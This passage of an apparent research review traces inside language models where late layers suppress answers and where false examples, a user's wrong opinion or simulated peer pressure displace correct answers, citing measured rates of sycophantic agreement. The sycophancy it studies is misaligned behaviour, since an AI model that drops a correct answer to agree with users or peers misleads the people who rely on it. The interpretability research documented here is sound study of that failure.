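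The head that most lowers the repeated name's logit in the finished 160M model was almost inactive at this stage, with less than 1% of its attention from the last position on the second "John". A thousand steps later that share was 85%, and the model had begun to recover. Dahiya and Blondin then copied the finished head's weights into the early model without changing anything else. The logit difference rose from −0.75 to +0.85, closing about 35% of the gap to its value at the end of training. The same transplant closed 68% of the gap in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model.

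Two independently trained GPT-2 models showed the same order, though with different heads. The order alone doesn't prove that copying causes suppression to form. Dahiya and Blondin point out that testing this would require changing how copying develops, either by altering the training data or by intervening during training. They also found the suppressing heads between about half and three quarters of the way through the three Pythia models, so "late" here doesn't mean the final layers.

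### Late MLPs and self-repair

MLPs suppress leading answers too. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave 1,209 factual prompts to Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. A typical prompt was about which sport Honus Wagner played professionally (baseball). MLPs in the late layers often lowered the logit of the model's top answer.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer that had raised the top answer's logit, two later changes partly made up for the loss. Another attention layer raised the logit more than before, which they named the Hydra effect, and the late MLPs lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit for ablations at middle layers. Their relative sizes varied with depth, and for ablations at layer 23 nearly all of the response came from the MLPs.

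One earlier hypothesis was that such self-repair comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages backups. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation because they found self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout.

After an attention head is ablated, a later MLP can appear to repair the damage when it has only stopped suppressing the head's effect. Suppose the head adds 1.0 to the logit of "baseball" and the MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1.0. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call this anti-erasure.

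They looked for it in individual neurons, the units inside an MLP that each add a fixed vector to the stream in varying amounts. They ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and measured

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's own contribution

If a head had contributed 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowered the logit by only 0.2, self-repair was the remaining 0.3. Often a few neurons accounted for much of the self-repair. When one head near the end of Llama 7B was ablated, the most responsive of the last layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases.

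The responsible neurons varied with the text rather than forming a small fixed set. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. In the same test, the last MLP's most responsive neuron usually lowered the right token's score, but the MLP as a whole usually raised it.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in every model family they tried, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it was close to zero, and on others it exceeded the ablated head's original contribution.

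They also found a cause that involves no later component at all. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector, so normalization divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

If the original logit is 15, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.3 through the first term, as much as all the self-repair in the example above. This effect makes up for around 30% of a head's contribution on average across many layers, though this is a rough estimate that Rushing and Nanda advise against treating as precise. The effect is a by-product of the ablation and is not evidence about suppression in the intact model.

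### Does ablation create the repair?

The remaining self-repair could come from backups that switch on after damage, or from opposition already present before it. Only the second would be evidence that later layers normally write against earlier ones. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues for the second.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers gradually changed the signal in these core neurons. The dose λ is 1 when the neuron is left intact, 0 at the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and −1 when it takes the value it has on the opposite statement. At each dose, they measured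 how much a later unit r contributed to the right verdict.

A backup that switches on after damage would contribute a constant amount until the signal had weakened enough, and then more. The measurements instead fell roughly on a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons, and γ is the strength of its response to them. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning it opposes whatever the core neurons support. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. At the two test doses, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma 2 9B lowered the margin for the right verdict by 2.1 in the intact model. As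 the core signal weakened and then reversed, the neuron's opposition fell to zero and then became support.

The dose scale also shows how strongly a standard ablation intervenes. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. The neutral point is 4, so setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2, beyond even the false statement's value. For a pair with activations of 4.5 and 3.5, the same ablation gives a dose of −8, though the researcher chose neither dose. Ahmad and colleagues found that replacing the activation with a dataset average is neutral on average but can also give individual pairs a large dose. This may explain some of the unevenness that Rushing and Nanda reported.

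On this account, the opposition is already active in the intact model, and ablation makes it look like a rescue. That supports McGrath and colleagues' finding about late MLPs but casts doubt on the idea that other components take over. Ahmad and colleagues also tested attention heads on the naming task in GPT-2 Small. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

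Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response in their audit, compared with 30% in Rushing and Nanda's work. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because removing a head's output, as Rushing and Nanda did, tends to shrink the final vector, while swapping a neuron's signal for the opposite one doesn't necessarily do so.

The evidence covers less than the paper's title suggests. The four larger models performed only one task, which had a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 units because their weights raise or lower words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights among them is weak evidence about the network as a whole. They studied neurons, heads and single directions within them, while McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers, where a real takeover remains possible. The result still matters for anyone who ablates a late component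 to see whether an earlier answer comes back. Replacing that component's activation with one from a matched prompt works better than setting it to zero, because the size of the change is then known.

### Four stages of inference

Copy suppression and erasing MLPs are individual mechanisms, but Lad and colleagues proposed a scheme that covers all of a model's layers, based on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from five families.

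| Stage | Where | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Join tokens into words and names | Heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, and deleting the first layer wrecks the output |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Build up meaning from context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows no clear prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that raise specific tokens multiply |
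| Residual sharpening | Last layers | Remove leftover features and adjust the scores | Neurons that lower specific tokens outnumber those that raise them |

When Lad and colleagues deleted a middle layer or swapped two neighbouring ones, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-prediction accuracy. Accuracy fell much more when they did this to the first layers or, in some models, the last.

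The fourth stage relies on suppression neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) had identified them by applying direct logit attribution to each neuron's weights. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a small group of related tokens and barely affects the rest, while a suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a group, for example tokens that contain an opening bracket.

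Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 Medium models that differed only in their random starting weights. In all five, prediction neurons became steadily more common after the midpoint, and suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the very end. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. A later study, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked neurons that recur across separately trained models and found them highly stable once formed, especially in later layers.

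Suppression neurons often make the right answer less likely. For example, the neurons that make years less likely are much more active when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain. Other neurons make years more likely in the same contexts, and adding up many imperfect signals may give a better estimate than any one signal. So lowering the probability of a right answer isn't by itself a sign that a suppression neuron is faulty.

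The evidence is mixed on whether the last layers make the model more confident, as the name "sharpening" suggests. Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice and found that repeating blocks from the later half concentrated the output on fewer tokens, but L10H7 spreads the output more widely. Suppression could produce either effect, since lowering weak candidates concentrates probability on the leading token and lowering the leading token spreads it out. The repeated blocks also contain prediction neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that suppression caused the concentration. Counting suppression neurons doesn't show how often they lower the leading token.

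Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as approximate. Several stages can occur in the same layer, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

Newer evidence supports a broad division between early and late layers. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B questions such as which month is four months from May, and altered the models' internal vectors. Shifting the vector of a word in the question, so that "May" looked more like "June", changed the answer mainly when done in the first two thirds of the layers. Shifting the vector at the last position towards a different answer was effective mainly in the last third.

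This suggests that inserting a competing answer is most effective in the last third of these models. However, the experiment did not test for suppression neurons, so it supports a split into two phases but not the fourth stage in particular.

### Neurons that change confidence but not the answer

Some last-layer neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues named entropy neurons, lower the model's confidence without favouring any other answer. They noticed the first one, in GPT-2 Medium, because it wrote an unusually large vector yet had the smallest spread of direct effects on the logits of any neuron in the model. Training penalizes large weights, so the neuron was presumably doing something useful.

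Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed how entropy neurons lower the model's confidence in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, about a dozen of which have almost no direct effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write nearly all their output into those dimensions, which makes the final vector longer. Normalization then divides the whole vector by a larger number, so all the logits shrink together.

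Suppose the logits are 4 for "Rome", 2 for "Paris" and 0 for "London", which gives probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If an entropy neuron doubles the divisor, the logits become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability of "Rome" falls by almost a quarter and its lead over "Paris" in logits halves, but the order stays the same however large the divisor becomes.

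To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with the divisor free to change and once with it fixed. Fixing the divisor didn't significantly change the effect on the loss for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but made it much smaller for the six entropy neurons. Direct logit attribution usually fixes the divisor too, so it misses most of what these neurons do. The researchers also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

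Repeated text shows one use for entropy neurons. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each twice in a row. On the second copy, the model could confidently predict the next token by looking up what had followed in the first, and one entropy neuron became much more active. When the researchers held that neuron at its average level from the first copy, the entropy of the output (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) fell by up to 70%. The neuron thus makes the model less confident. On ordinary text, it slightly raised the loss when the model was right but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

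Much of the neuron's activity depended on heads in the middle of the network that detect repetition. Disabling the most important of these heads made the neuron considerably less active, and disabling three reduced its activity nearly to the level on the first copy. The late reduction in confidence is therefore a response to earlier copying, as in copy suppression, but it reaches the output by a different route.

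Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which move the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies in the training text. Those frequencies are a good fallback when the model is uncertain. The neurons change the logits directly, by different amounts for different tokens, so in principle they could change which token ranks first when two candidates are close. One neuron in Pythia 410M brings the output closer to the training frequencies by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones, because the model already predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

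The divisor can help show why an answer's probability fell in the late layers. If holding the divisor constant removes most of the fall, the fall came from a general loss of confidence, not from later layers writing against that answer in particular.

### Conversion into the output's language or medium

The top token can also change in late layers while the meaning stays the same. Suppose a model translates the German "Hund" into Spanish. If a lens shows "dog" in the middle layers and "perro" at the end, the later layers have replaced one token with another, but both words name the same animal. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler et al., 2024) found representations centred on English inside Llama 2 when it worked in other languages.

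The change is even more visible in models that handle speech. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) studied models whose vocabulary contains both text tokens and speech tokens, which are short units of sound. Their main example, built on Llama 3.2 3B, takes speech as input and continues it in speech. They used the logit lens to measure the total probability each layer gave to text tokens and to speech tokens. Speech tokens dominated in layers 0 to 2, text tokens in layers 3 to 25, and speech tokens again in layers 26 to 28.

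The text read from the middle layers was meaningful. For about 62% of spoken words, the written form was among the lens's top ten tokens at some layer and some moment during the word. Randomly chosen words of similar frequency appeared there much less often. After the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the written token "London" appeared in the middle layers, although nobody had said it. The models had not been trained in transcription, and the middle-layer readings contained mishearings, such as "line" for "lime".

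This detour through text depends on how the model learned. Sternberg and colleagues trained several versions of the model themselves. In the version that started as a text model and was trained on sequences that switched between speech and text, the spoken word was recoverable in 49% of cases. The figure was 4% without the mixed sequences, and 2% with mixed sequences but random starting weights. The conversion in the last layers therefore comes partly from the model's earlier training on text alone.

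Sternberg and colleagues read the layers but did not intervene on them, so they can't say whether the model needs the written "London" to produce the spoken one. They also did not identify the components that carry out the conversion. Those components could suppress the text tokens, displace them with speech tokens, or do both.

Counting late changes in the top token would still record an override whenever the last layers turned "London" into sound, or "dog" into "perro". To avoid this, a study has to treat all forms of an answer as one candidate and add up their probabilities before comparing the total with those of other answers. "London" then counts as overridden only if the model goes on to name another city.

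## At what depth do false examples and user opinions displace a correct answer?

Misleading text in a prompt takes effect between about a quarter and two thirds of the way through a model. False examples cause some late overrides. A user's wrong opinion seems mainly to prevent the correct answer from getting ahead, because on average that answer never takes a clear lead when the opinion is in the prompt.

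### False examples

A few-shot prompt gives the model several solved examples before the real question. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied what happens when the labels on those examples are false. They tested 11 models, all now several years old and with up to 20 billion parameters, on 14 text classification datasets for tasks such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech. In the main condition, they permuted the labels consistently, so that every positive review in a prompt might be labeled "negative".

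After 40 false examples, the accuracy of GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters) was 28 percentage points lower than after 40 correct ones. Random labels lowered accuracy by 15 points, and an even mixture of correct and permuted labels lowered it by 12. On tasks with more than two labels, the model became about twice as likely to choose the specific wrong label that the permutation assigned, which shows that it was following the false pattern and not just making random errors.

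Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to read the models' predictions at every layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the prompt contained correct or false examples. The accuracies diverged at what they call the critical layer, and from there accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. For GPT-J, they defined the critical layer as the one where the accuracy gap reaches half its final size.

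| Model | Layers | Critical layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 28 | 13–14 | 46–50% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 9 | 28% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 13–17 | 41–53% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, instruction-tuned | 44 | 10–13 | 23–30% |

The critical layer was nearly the same across datasets within a model, but its relative depth varied by a factor of two between models. The "overthinking" in the paper's title is the fall in accuracy after this layer. With false examples, the prediction at GPT-J's layer 16 was more accurate than the final output on all but one dataset, and the prediction at Llama 2 7B's layer 19 was more accurate on all 14 datasets.

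To find which components were responsible, Halawi and colleagues zeroed the outputs of GPT-J's attention heads, its MLPs, or both in every layer after the sixteenth.

| Removed after layer 16 | Accuracy, false labels | Accuracy, correct labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% | 28.1 |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% | 16.9 |
| MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% | 27.9 |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% | 16.3 |

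Removing the late heads narrowed the gap almost as much as removing the late layers entirely, while removing the MLPs barely changed it. But a 16-point gap remained even when nothing after layer 16 ran, so more than half of the original gap had arisen by then. The late override accounts for the other 12 points.

The effect was smaller in the other two models in this experiment. Removing late heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy under false labels from 42.0% to 46.1%. GPT-NeoX's accuracy went from 45.2% to 44.4%, a change smaller than the standard error. The heads removed from GPT-NeoX came after layer 32 of 44, long after the layers where the instruction-tuned version's curves separate, so most of the copying may already have happened.

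For a task with two labels, the study counted a prediction as correct if the right label's probability was above its own median across the dataset. This removes any constant bias the lens has towards one label, but it also means that a prediction at layer 16 could count as correct even if the wrong label scored higher. The accuracy figures therefore don't directly count how often the right label outscored the wrong one at an earlier layer and then fell behind.

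Two further results support the idea that the middle layers hold a real answer. Belrose and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a tuned lens, as described earlier, so the pattern doesn't depend on the logit lens. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" in a film-review task with "A" and "B", the accuracy of the early predictions fell to chance. The early answer therefore seems to come from the labels' ordinary meanings, which the false examples then contradict.

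### False induction heads

An induction head completes repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" occurred earlier in the text and "Harry" comes up again, the head attends to the earlier "Potter" and raises its score. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do something similar with categories, and named them false induction heads. Such a head has three properties:

- It attends to the labels of earlier examples.
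- It attends mostly to labels that follow inputs of the same class as the current one.
- It raises the scores of the labels it attends to.

Suppose a prompt labels "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport", and ends with "beet". A false induction head attends from the end of the prompt to the "sport" label that follows each earlier vegetable, which makes the model more likely to answer "sport".

They measured the first two properties with a single score:

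PM = (attention to labels after same-class inputs) − (attention to labels after other inputs) / (number of labels − 1)

With three possible labels, a head that gives 0.6 of its attention to the labels after vegetables and a total of 0.2 to the other labels scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that divides its attention evenly among the three classes scores 0. In each model shown, these scores stayed low in the early layers and rose around the depth where the accuracy gap appeared, probably because a head can match "beet" to "tomato" only after earlier layers have encoded that both are vegetables.

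Next they ablated the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. This reduced the accuracy gap by an average of 38.9% over the 14 datasets, with little loss on correct examples. Removing five random heads barely helped. They had chosen the top five using only a toy task with vegetables, sports and animals, so these heads evidently serve more than one task. When only half the labels were false, the average reduction was 15.1%, and the gap widened on two of the datasets.

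On average, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, while the difference for random sets of five heads was close to zero. Because the five heads copy what they attend to, they seem to displace the correct label by raising the false one's score, the reverse of what copy-suppression heads do. They may also lower the correct label's score. Setting the heads to zero makes the 38.9% hard to interpret exactly, and Halawi and colleagues suggest using average outputs instead.

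### A user's wrong opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured it in seven models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects, and added a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" to them, always naming a wrong option.

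The models agreed with the wrong option in 63.7% of cases on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures include questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate how often an opinion displaced a correct answer. Whether users said they were experts or beginners changed agreement by at most 4.4%. Using "I believe" instead of "they believe" had a larger effect, increasing agreement by 13.6% on average.

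To follow the answer through the layers, Wang and colleagues took the logit-lens scores of the four options and rescaled them:

DS(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

The model's most favoured option scores 1 and its least favoured scores 0. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (2024, 32 layers), no option stood out in the first ten layers, with or without the user's opinion. The curves separated at around layers 16 to 19. The model came to prefer the user's answer when given the opinion, and the correct answer otherwise.

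In these curves, the opinion seems to prevent a preference for the correct answer rather than override one, despite the word "overridden" in the title. With the opinion in the prompt, the correct answer was not strongly favoured at any layer, and Wang and colleagues say the opinion stops the usual preference from emerging. The curves are averages, though, so on a minority of questions the correct answer could still have led at earlier layers and then lost its lead.

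Their other evidence for a late effect is weaker. They found that the full output distributions with and without the opinion differed very little until the final layers. The paper reports the largest difference in Llama near layer 23 in one place and at layer 32, the last layer, in another. Replacing the activation at layer 32 with the one from the run without an opinion cut sycophancy by 36%. But the activation at the last layer includes everything that earlier layers have added, so replacing it can change the answer whichever layer the opinion took effect in.

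### The opinion arrives before the answer

Chen, Ying and colleagues located the effect more precisely in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (September 2026), using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly, answered correctly again when the options were reordered, and then got wrong when the user stated a wrong opinion. Llama agreed with at least one wrong opinion on 32.8% of the questions it had answered correctly both times.

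In Llama, the logit lens gave all four options a probability close to 25% up to layer 16. From layer 17, the correct answer rose quickly if the prompt contained no user opinion, and the user's answer rose quickly instead if it did. This is the pattern expected from prevention, since no answer was ahead before layer 17.

A lens can only show information that is already in the form of an answer. To look for the opinion in other forms, Chen and colleagues patched the vector at the last position, one layer at a time, from the run without an opinion into the run with one. They measured how much of the original preference returned:

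recovery = (d_patched − d_misled) / (d_plain − d_misled)

Here d is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. If d is 4 without the opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching, the recovery is 0.5.

To separate the opinion's effect from ordinary answer retrieval, they also made a third prompt with no opinion, in which the correct option and a wrong one swapped letters. The model's answer changes here too, say from D to B, but only because B is now correct. Patching into this prompt had no effect before layer 17, whereas patching into the prompt with the opinion began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. So the opinion reaches the last position about five layers before the model retrieves an answer, and then influences which answer it retrieves.

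Two groups of attention heads carry out these steps. Heads in layer 17 and later retrieve the answer, right or wrong, and matter with or without a user opinion in the prompt. Earlier heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, matter only when there is an opinion. Replacing the outputs of the four most influential opinion heads with their outputs from the plain run lowered the sycophancy rate from 100% to 13.5%. The rate started at 100% because the researchers had selected questions that the model answered sycophantically. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads.

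Opinion heads appear to carry a pointer to the user's choice rather than the answer itself. When Chen and colleagues copied a retrieval head's output into an unrelated question, the first question's wrong answer became much more likely there. Copying an opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect. This would make sense if the output meant something like "the option the user named", which refers to nothing in a different prompt.

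Eight of the ten most influential early heads stayed the same when the user described the answer without using any of its words, for instance "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. None of the top ten opinion heads passed the standard tests for an induction head. This suggests that opinions and false examples mislead models through different components, although no one has compared the two directly in a single model.

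A user can also express doubt without naming another answer, by asking "Are you sure?". This involved a largely different set of early heads, with only four of the top ten the same in both cases. Several of these heads carried information about the model's first, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they suppress it. The evidence for suppression is weaker, because patching shows that the heads contribute to the change of answer, but finding the correct answer in their outputs with a probe does not show that they lower its score. The model had also given the correct answer in its previous reply, rather than ranking it first at an earlier layer of the current pass.

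### Pressure from simulated peers

Models increasingly work in groups and read each other's answers. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 400 humanities questions for which it assigned the correct answer a probability above 0.8. Each prompt contained arguments from three other models for the same wrong option, followed by a statement that all three agreed.

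The model yielded on an estimated 75.8% of the questions when all three peers argued for the wrong answer, and on 5.3% when one of them argued for the correct answer instead. It yielded on 97.8% when the prompt presented the arguments as the model's own earlier messages, and on 44.0% when a single user forcefully asserted the wrong answer. These rates are estimates based on the vector at layer 25, not counts of the model's written answers. The model counts as yielding on a question if that vector lies closer to the typical vector for the wrong answer than to the one for the correct answer.

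In most of the strong conditions, the wrong answer overtook the correct one at layer 17. In two versions that presented the arguments as a software tool's output, this happened at layers 14 and 16. Patching gave a similar location. Kumarappan and Mujoo took the last-position vector from a run without peers and inserted it into the run with peers. Peer pressure had lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.76, and the table shows how much of that drop patching reversed.

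| Layer of the inserted vector | Probability restored |
|---|---|
| 10–12 | None |
| 14 | 0.29 |
| 16 | 0.67 |
| 18 or later | About 0.74 |

A clean vector inserted at layer 10 makes no difference because attention heads in the following layers bring in information from the peers' arguments, which misleads the model again. After layer 18, the correct answer stays in place, even though the remaining 14 layers can still attend to the same arguments. This is strong evidence against a late override in this setting, and Mistral 7B gave almost the same result. Within layers 14 to 18, the effect came from attention, and patching the MLPs made no measurable difference.

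Kumarappan and Mujoo also trained a probe at each layer to read the correct answer from runs without pressure, then applied it unchanged to runs with pressure. At the last layer, the probe was right 18.8% of the time with ordinary peer pressure and 1.5% of the time when the arguments appeared as the model's own messages, compared with 25% for guessing. They take accuracy below chance as a sign that the wrong answer has replaced the correct one. That is a fair description of the output, but a last-layer probe trained on correct answers mainly learns which letter the model is about to produce. It will therefore give the wrong letter whenever the model is about to, even if other directions in the vector still hold the correct answer. Testing for that would require a new probe trained on runs with pressure.

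In another experiment, Kumarappan and Mujoo used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a layer's vector into many separate features, and reset the 100 features that peer pressure had changed most. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 21.9 points, mostly because of restoring features that the pressure had weakened, so they describe the mechanism as suppression. But the probability of the correct answer rose by only 3.5 points, and the rest went to the other two wrong options. The pressure had apparently weakened part of the reasoning that leads to an answer, rather than a finished answer.

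### Three studies of the same model

Three of these groups studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so their layer numbers can be compared directly, give or take one layer for differences in numbering.

| What happens | Layer (of 32) | Relative depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opinion reaches the last position | About 12 | 38% | Chen and colleagues |
| Peer pressure corrupts the last position | 14–18 | 44–56% | Kumarappan and Mujoo |
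| An answer first becomes visible to the logit lens | 17 | 53% | Chen and colleagues |
| The wrong answer overtakes the correct one under peer pressure | 17 in most strong conditions | 53% | Kumarappan and Mujoo |
| Preferences with and without an opinion separate | 16–19 | 50–59% | Wang and colleagues |

The results agree well, considering that the groups used different questions and different kinds of pressure. In this model, misleading statements take effect in the middle layers, just before or while the answer forms. Chen and colleagues found that answers in Gemma 2 9B become visible from layer 28 of 42, or 67% of depth, so the location isn't the same in all model families.

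In one measurement that doesn't fit the pattern, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that the wrong answer to a humanities question took over only at layer 27, or 84% of depth, when a single user forcefully asserted it. For questions that required calculation, it took over at layer 16. The humanities result could be a real late override, but it may also result from averaging. The study gives one onset layer for each type of prompt, which suggests that the layer comes from a curve averaged over all the questions. The user's answer prevailed on only 44% of the humanities questions, compared with 65.5% of the calculation questions. When the two answers prevail about equally often, the average curve may cross late or not at all, even if the answer to each question was settled by layer 18.

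### Does training for helpfulness cause it?

The mechanism behind sycophancy is present before reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training stage to which many researchers attribute it. In RLHF, developers reward answers that people rate highly. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four model families on the same questions, under three kinds of pressure. The base model gave in at least as often in 10 of the 12 comparisons. For example, when the arguments were presented as the model's own earlier messages, the Qwen 2.5 7B base model yielded on 92.0% of the questions and the tuned version on 37.9%.

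Chen and colleagues likewise found that seven of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads were already among the top ten in the base model. But further training more than doubled the average effect of the strongest opinion heads, from 0.051 to 0.116 on the recovery scale, and left the heads that retrieve answers almost unchanged. Both studies found that pretraining creates the mechanism, but they differ on whether later training strengthens or weakens it. That may depend on the model and on who appears to be making the false statement.

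### Do models register the error?

A model could fail to retrieve the correct answer and still carry some signal that the user is wrong. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that this signal exists and that later processing overrides it. Pandey ranked the attention heads of 12 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, by how much each head's output differed between prompts with a wrong opinion and prompts with a correct one. A second ranking compared false statements with true ones, with no user involved. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

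In Gemma 2 2B, setting the 13 shared heads to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements hardly changed (69% before and 70% after). The heads apparently reduce sycophancy in that model. In Qwen3-8B, however, the same intervention lowered sycophancy by 61 points. The shared heads respond to falsehood in both models, but they don't have a consistent effect on agreement.

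Pandey also used the logit lens to look for an override. He split the questions into those on which a model had resisted a wrong opinion and those on which it had agreed, then tracked the difference between the two groups' average scores across the layers. The difference peaked before the final layer in two of the three models.

| Model | Depth of peak | Difference at peak | Difference at last layer |
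|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 73% | 20.1 | 8.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 94% | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The late decline in the two smaller models doesn't show that they compute the correct answer and then override it, though Pandey interprets it that way. Suppose the model leans towards correcting the user by 5 logits at a middle layer in both groups, and later layers reverse this to −4 in the group where it ends up agreeing. The difference between the groups would rise from 0 to 9. An override therefore makes the groups diverge late, whereas Pandey found that they were furthest apart before the end. If later layers weakened all the scores, as entropy neurons do, that would explain the decline just as well.

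Pandey's results are thus good evidence that models register a user's error somewhere, but not that they favored a correct answer at first and then displaced it. This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding that opinion heads carry the user's answer and very little information about the correct one. They suggest that the heads Pandey identified reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion, because he found them by comparing wrong opinions with correct ones.

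### A statement in the prompt against a memorized fact

The same conflict arises when no user is seeking agreement. If a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland, the model can answer from the prompt or from what it memorized in training. Wang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick that traced the outcome of such conflicts to particular attention heads. That work mostly concerned facts such as world capitals, and Wang and colleagues say its findings generalized poorly to other kinds of knowledge.

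The newer experiments suggest that a bare false statement and a user's opinion act through much the same parts of the model. Chen and colleagues tested the base version of Llama with a plain assertion, "The answer is (B)", in place of the user's opinion, and found largely the same early heads. They also used trivia questions without answer options, so the model had to recall the correct answer. The false answer in the prompt was the model's own next-best guess. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same as for multiple-choice questions.

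How often a user's assertion displaces the correct answer depends on the type of question. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that a single user's assertion did so on 34% of biology questions and 38% of conceptual physics questions, which mostly call for stored facts. The rate was 65.5% on questions that required calculation and 78.1% on computer science questions, though there were only 32 of the latter. They suggest that a model can check a claim against a stored fact in a single pass through its layers, but can't do this when the correct result takes several steps to work out. Peer pressure was about equally effective on humanities and calculation questions, so this explanation doesn't cover every kind of misleading statement.

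### Step-by-step reasoning

All the results so far concern a model that answers immediately. A model that first writes out its reasoning makes a new pass through its layers for every token, and each pass can use what earlier passes produced. The model can therefore switch between favoring the correct answer and favoring a false one as the text goes on, as well as from layer to layer.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared immediate answers with step-by-step reasoning in six models. Some prompts included a suggestion from the user, and others included one from "a Stanford professor". The table shows how often the models abandoned correct answers they had given without any suggestion.

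| Model | User, immediate | User, with reasoning | Professor, immediate | Professor, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

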